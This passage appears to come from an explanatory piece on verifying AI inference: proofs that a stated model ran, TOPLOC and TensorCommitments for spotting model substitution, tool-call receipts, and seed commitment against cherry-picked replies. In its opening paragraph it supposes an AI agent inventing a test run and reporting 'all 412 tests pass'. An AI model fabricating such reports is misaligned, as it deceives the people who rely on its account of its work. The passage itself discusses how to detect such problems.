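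Basu's more basic objection is that a model can run correctly and still give a false answer. If the agent invents a test run, a valid proof shows that the stated model wrote "all 412 tests pass" in response to that prompt, but not whether the claim is true. Even if the prompt contains the test output, the proof doesn't show that the output came from a real run.

The usual reply is that such proofs show which model ran, not what the agent did. A provider might charge for a large model but secretly answer with a cheaper one, and customers would have trouble telling from the text. Basu accepts that proofs of computation could be combined with receipts for tool calls, so that the proof identifies the model and the receipt records what the tool returned.

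Other ways to check for a substitution take less computation. TOPLOC compares compact records of a model's internal calculations, and TensorCommitments uses commitments designed for the arithmetic that models do, though its verifier needs a GPU. Like a full proof, neither shows whether the reply is true.

Even a full proof covers only the run that the company chose to show. Because replies vary at random, a company could run the agreed model 50 times on the same prompt, choose the most convenient reply and provide a valid proof for it. The customer can prevent this by supplying the random seed, or by having both sides commit to a seed before the run.
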